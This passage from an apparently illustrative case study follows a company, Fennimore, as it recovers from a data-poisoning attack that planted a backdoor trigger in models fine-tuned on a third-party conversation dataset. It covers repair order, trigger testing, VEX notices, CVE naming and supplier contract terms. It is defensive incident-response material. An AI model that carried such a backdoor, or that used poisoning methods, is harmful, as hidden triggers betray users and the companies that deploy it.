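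The Summary model stays out of service despite its clean test result, because its base model was trained on 96 poisoned conversations and the test covers only one trigger. Fennimore uses the test to decide which models to repair first and to check the repaired versions.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends retraining from trusted baselines, and lineage shows which baselines to trust. Chat started from a base model published in 2025, so Fennimore can repeat the fine-tuning from there. The Coalition's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that attackers can also alter weights in storage or during transfer, so Fennimore first checks the base model's digest. It leaves everything from `fixit-forum` out of the retraining, in case Tessel missed some of the attacker's posts.

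Fennimore repairs its models in the order set by the lineage graph. It has to finish repairing Chat before it can quantize a new Chat Lite, retrain the sales team's adapter or generate new answers for the mobile team's student model. It replaces Kiosk with the repaired Chat. It also retrains the model that learned from synthetic conversations, this time leaving those conversations out. Only Orrin can repair the base model behind Summary, so Fennimore rebuilds Summary on a different one. It retires two of the three unknown models and trains a documented replacement for the third.

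Nelson and colleagues recommend checking restored systems before using them in production and monitoring them afterwards. For each model, Fennimore repeats the trigger test on the exact file it will release, then watches the logs for any mention of the fake shop.

### Telling customers with VEX notices

Some of Fennimore's customers run its models on their own computers, so Fennimore can't quarantine those copies. It sends its first notice on Monday, long before it has finished investigating.

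Software companies can send such notices in a machine-readable form called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines the contents. Each statement gives one status for one vulnerability in one or more products.

| Status | What the status requires | How Fennimore uses it | What to add for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
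| Under investigation | No extra field; the author should update it later | All the held models that customers have, on Monday | Whether to stop using the model meanwhile |
| Affected | A statement of recommended action | Chat, once the digests match | Digests of all known copies, and instructions for adapters, students and saved outputs |
| Not affected | A standard justification or a written explanation | Triage, once its files match the May digests | The records that clear it and the date of the check |
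| Fixed | Confirmation that the listed product contains the fix | The retrained Chat | The new digest, the parent's digest and the data removed |

VEX has no default status, so a customer cannot assume that a model missing from the notice is safe. Fennimore should therefore also list any models customers have from the 23 it cleared on Monday. It should identify every model by digest, which CISA allows, because the original and repaired versions may both be named "Chat".

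The standard justifications for "not affected" don't suit models well. Four of the five concern vulnerable code or built-in protections against its use. The fifth, that the vulnerable component is not present, would be true of Parts if the notice defined the component as the 412 conversations, but false if it defined it as RepairTalk version 3, some of which Parts used. A written explanation is clearer. A trigger test that found nothing is not enough reason for Fennimore to use the justification that the vulnerable code never runs.

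Devashri Datta, an independent researcher, has proposed an extension called AIVEX with fields for a model's provenance and life-cycle stage. In mid-2026 she told SecurityWeek (*Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat*) that the CycloneDX working group was considering it and that the industry had no standard for such cases.

### What to call the vulnerability

Every VEX statement has to identify a vulnerability. For software, the identifier is usually a CVE number from the CVE Program's public catalogue of security flaws. There is no equally established system for identifying poisoned datasets and models.

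The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, allow but do not require the organizations that assign CVE numbers to treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability. The rules' examples include backdoors and supply-chain compromises. Tessel could therefore request a number but could not count on getting one.

It is also unclear how many vulnerability numbers one attack should have. Under the rules, assigners should consider whether flaws can be fixed independently. Removing 412 conversations fixes RepairTalk but not Chat or Orrin's model, so the attack could reasonably count as one vulnerability or several.

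NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most supposed flaws in models are flaws in the software around them, and that giving them CVE numbers would add noise. It allows one possible exception, for deliberate poisoning that leaves a reproducible backdoor in particular weight files. Chat fits that exception, and a shared CVE number would help because Tessel, Orrin and Fennimore all have to warn people about the same attack.

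Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, considered what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposed standard fields for recording AI vulnerabilities. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 2,000 of roughly 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive numbers. The minutes mention unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, but not poisoned training data.

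VEX lets the author of a notice create an identifier, which is enough for now. Tessel calls the attack `TESSEL-2026-003`, and Orrin and Fennimore use the same name. If each company had invented its own, a customer with products from two of them might have thought it was dealing with separate attacks.

### Which records had to come from someone else

Fennimore could not have completed the response using only its own registry. For each step, the table shows the outside record, or the record of an earlier stage, that the step relied on.

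| Step | Upstream record needed | Who holds it | Fallback if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the warning | Source label, digests, and dates when records entered and left the dataset | Tessel | Suspect every download of version 3 |
| Preserve evidence | The dataset as delivered, with digests | Fennimore, or Tessel's archive | Save the surviving copies and note what is missing |
| Trace forward | Bills of materials and training-run records | Orrin and Fennimore's training teams | Search logs and compare weights |
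| Sort the models | Download dates and a source label for each example | Whoever trained each model | Keep the model on hold |
| Quarantine | Digests of all released and converted files | Model vendors and Fennimore's conversion logs | Block by name and location, and search disks for copies |
| Switch to a fallback | The fallback's lineage and original digest | Its developer | Use a model that predates the attack, or have staff do the work |
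| Test | The trigger or samples of the poison | Tessel | Scan for backdoors, but only to set priorities |
| Repair | A clean parent model and clean data | The base model's developer and Tessel | Remove the whole source or change the base model |
| Tell customers | The shared identifier and a list of who received each file | Tessel for the identifier, Fennimore's sales and download records for the list | Publish a notice with digests |

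### Contract terms that secure the records

Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts require suppliers to disclose vulnerabilities, threats and incidents. Such a clause would have required Tessel's original email, but not necessarily the digests or the explanation of the dates.

Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's advice to manufacturers, has more specific terms. The vendor would supply a bill of materials and a history of the model's training, update both when it retrains the model or changes important data, and report compromised components. It would also confirm that the records are materially accurate and complete, accept audits if errors contribute to a failure, and obtain the same information from its own suppliers. A vendor that refuses to disclose some details could place them in escrow with a third party or allow an outside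 security review.

Those terms would have helped Fennimore considerably, but its experience suggests making some of them more exact. Its next contract with Tessel should require:

- a warning within 24 hours of confirming an attack, even if the details have to follow later
- a source label, a digest, and the dates of addition and removal for every conversation
- samples of the poison under a confidentiality agreement, so that customers can test their models
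- a restricted archive of every weekly state of the dataset, kept for as long as customers run models trained on it

The contract with Orrin should set a deadline for Orrin to check a list of digests against its training data. A deadline of one working day would have avoided most of the wait over Summary. The contract should also require a digest for each model file, and either a repaired model or a refund if poisoning reaches the product.

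Foley & Lardner warn that a vendor's own statements may not be enough for major litigation or a forensic investigation. Fennimore could ask an outside auditor to check a sample of Orrin's records each year, before an attack gives Orrin a reason to hide a mistake.

The developer of the public base model behind Chat has made no contractual promises to Fennimore, so Fennimore has to save the model card, commit and digest itself when it downloads such a model. It also needs an internal rule that no model goes into service without recorded lineage, because gaps in its own records caused most of Monday's hold.
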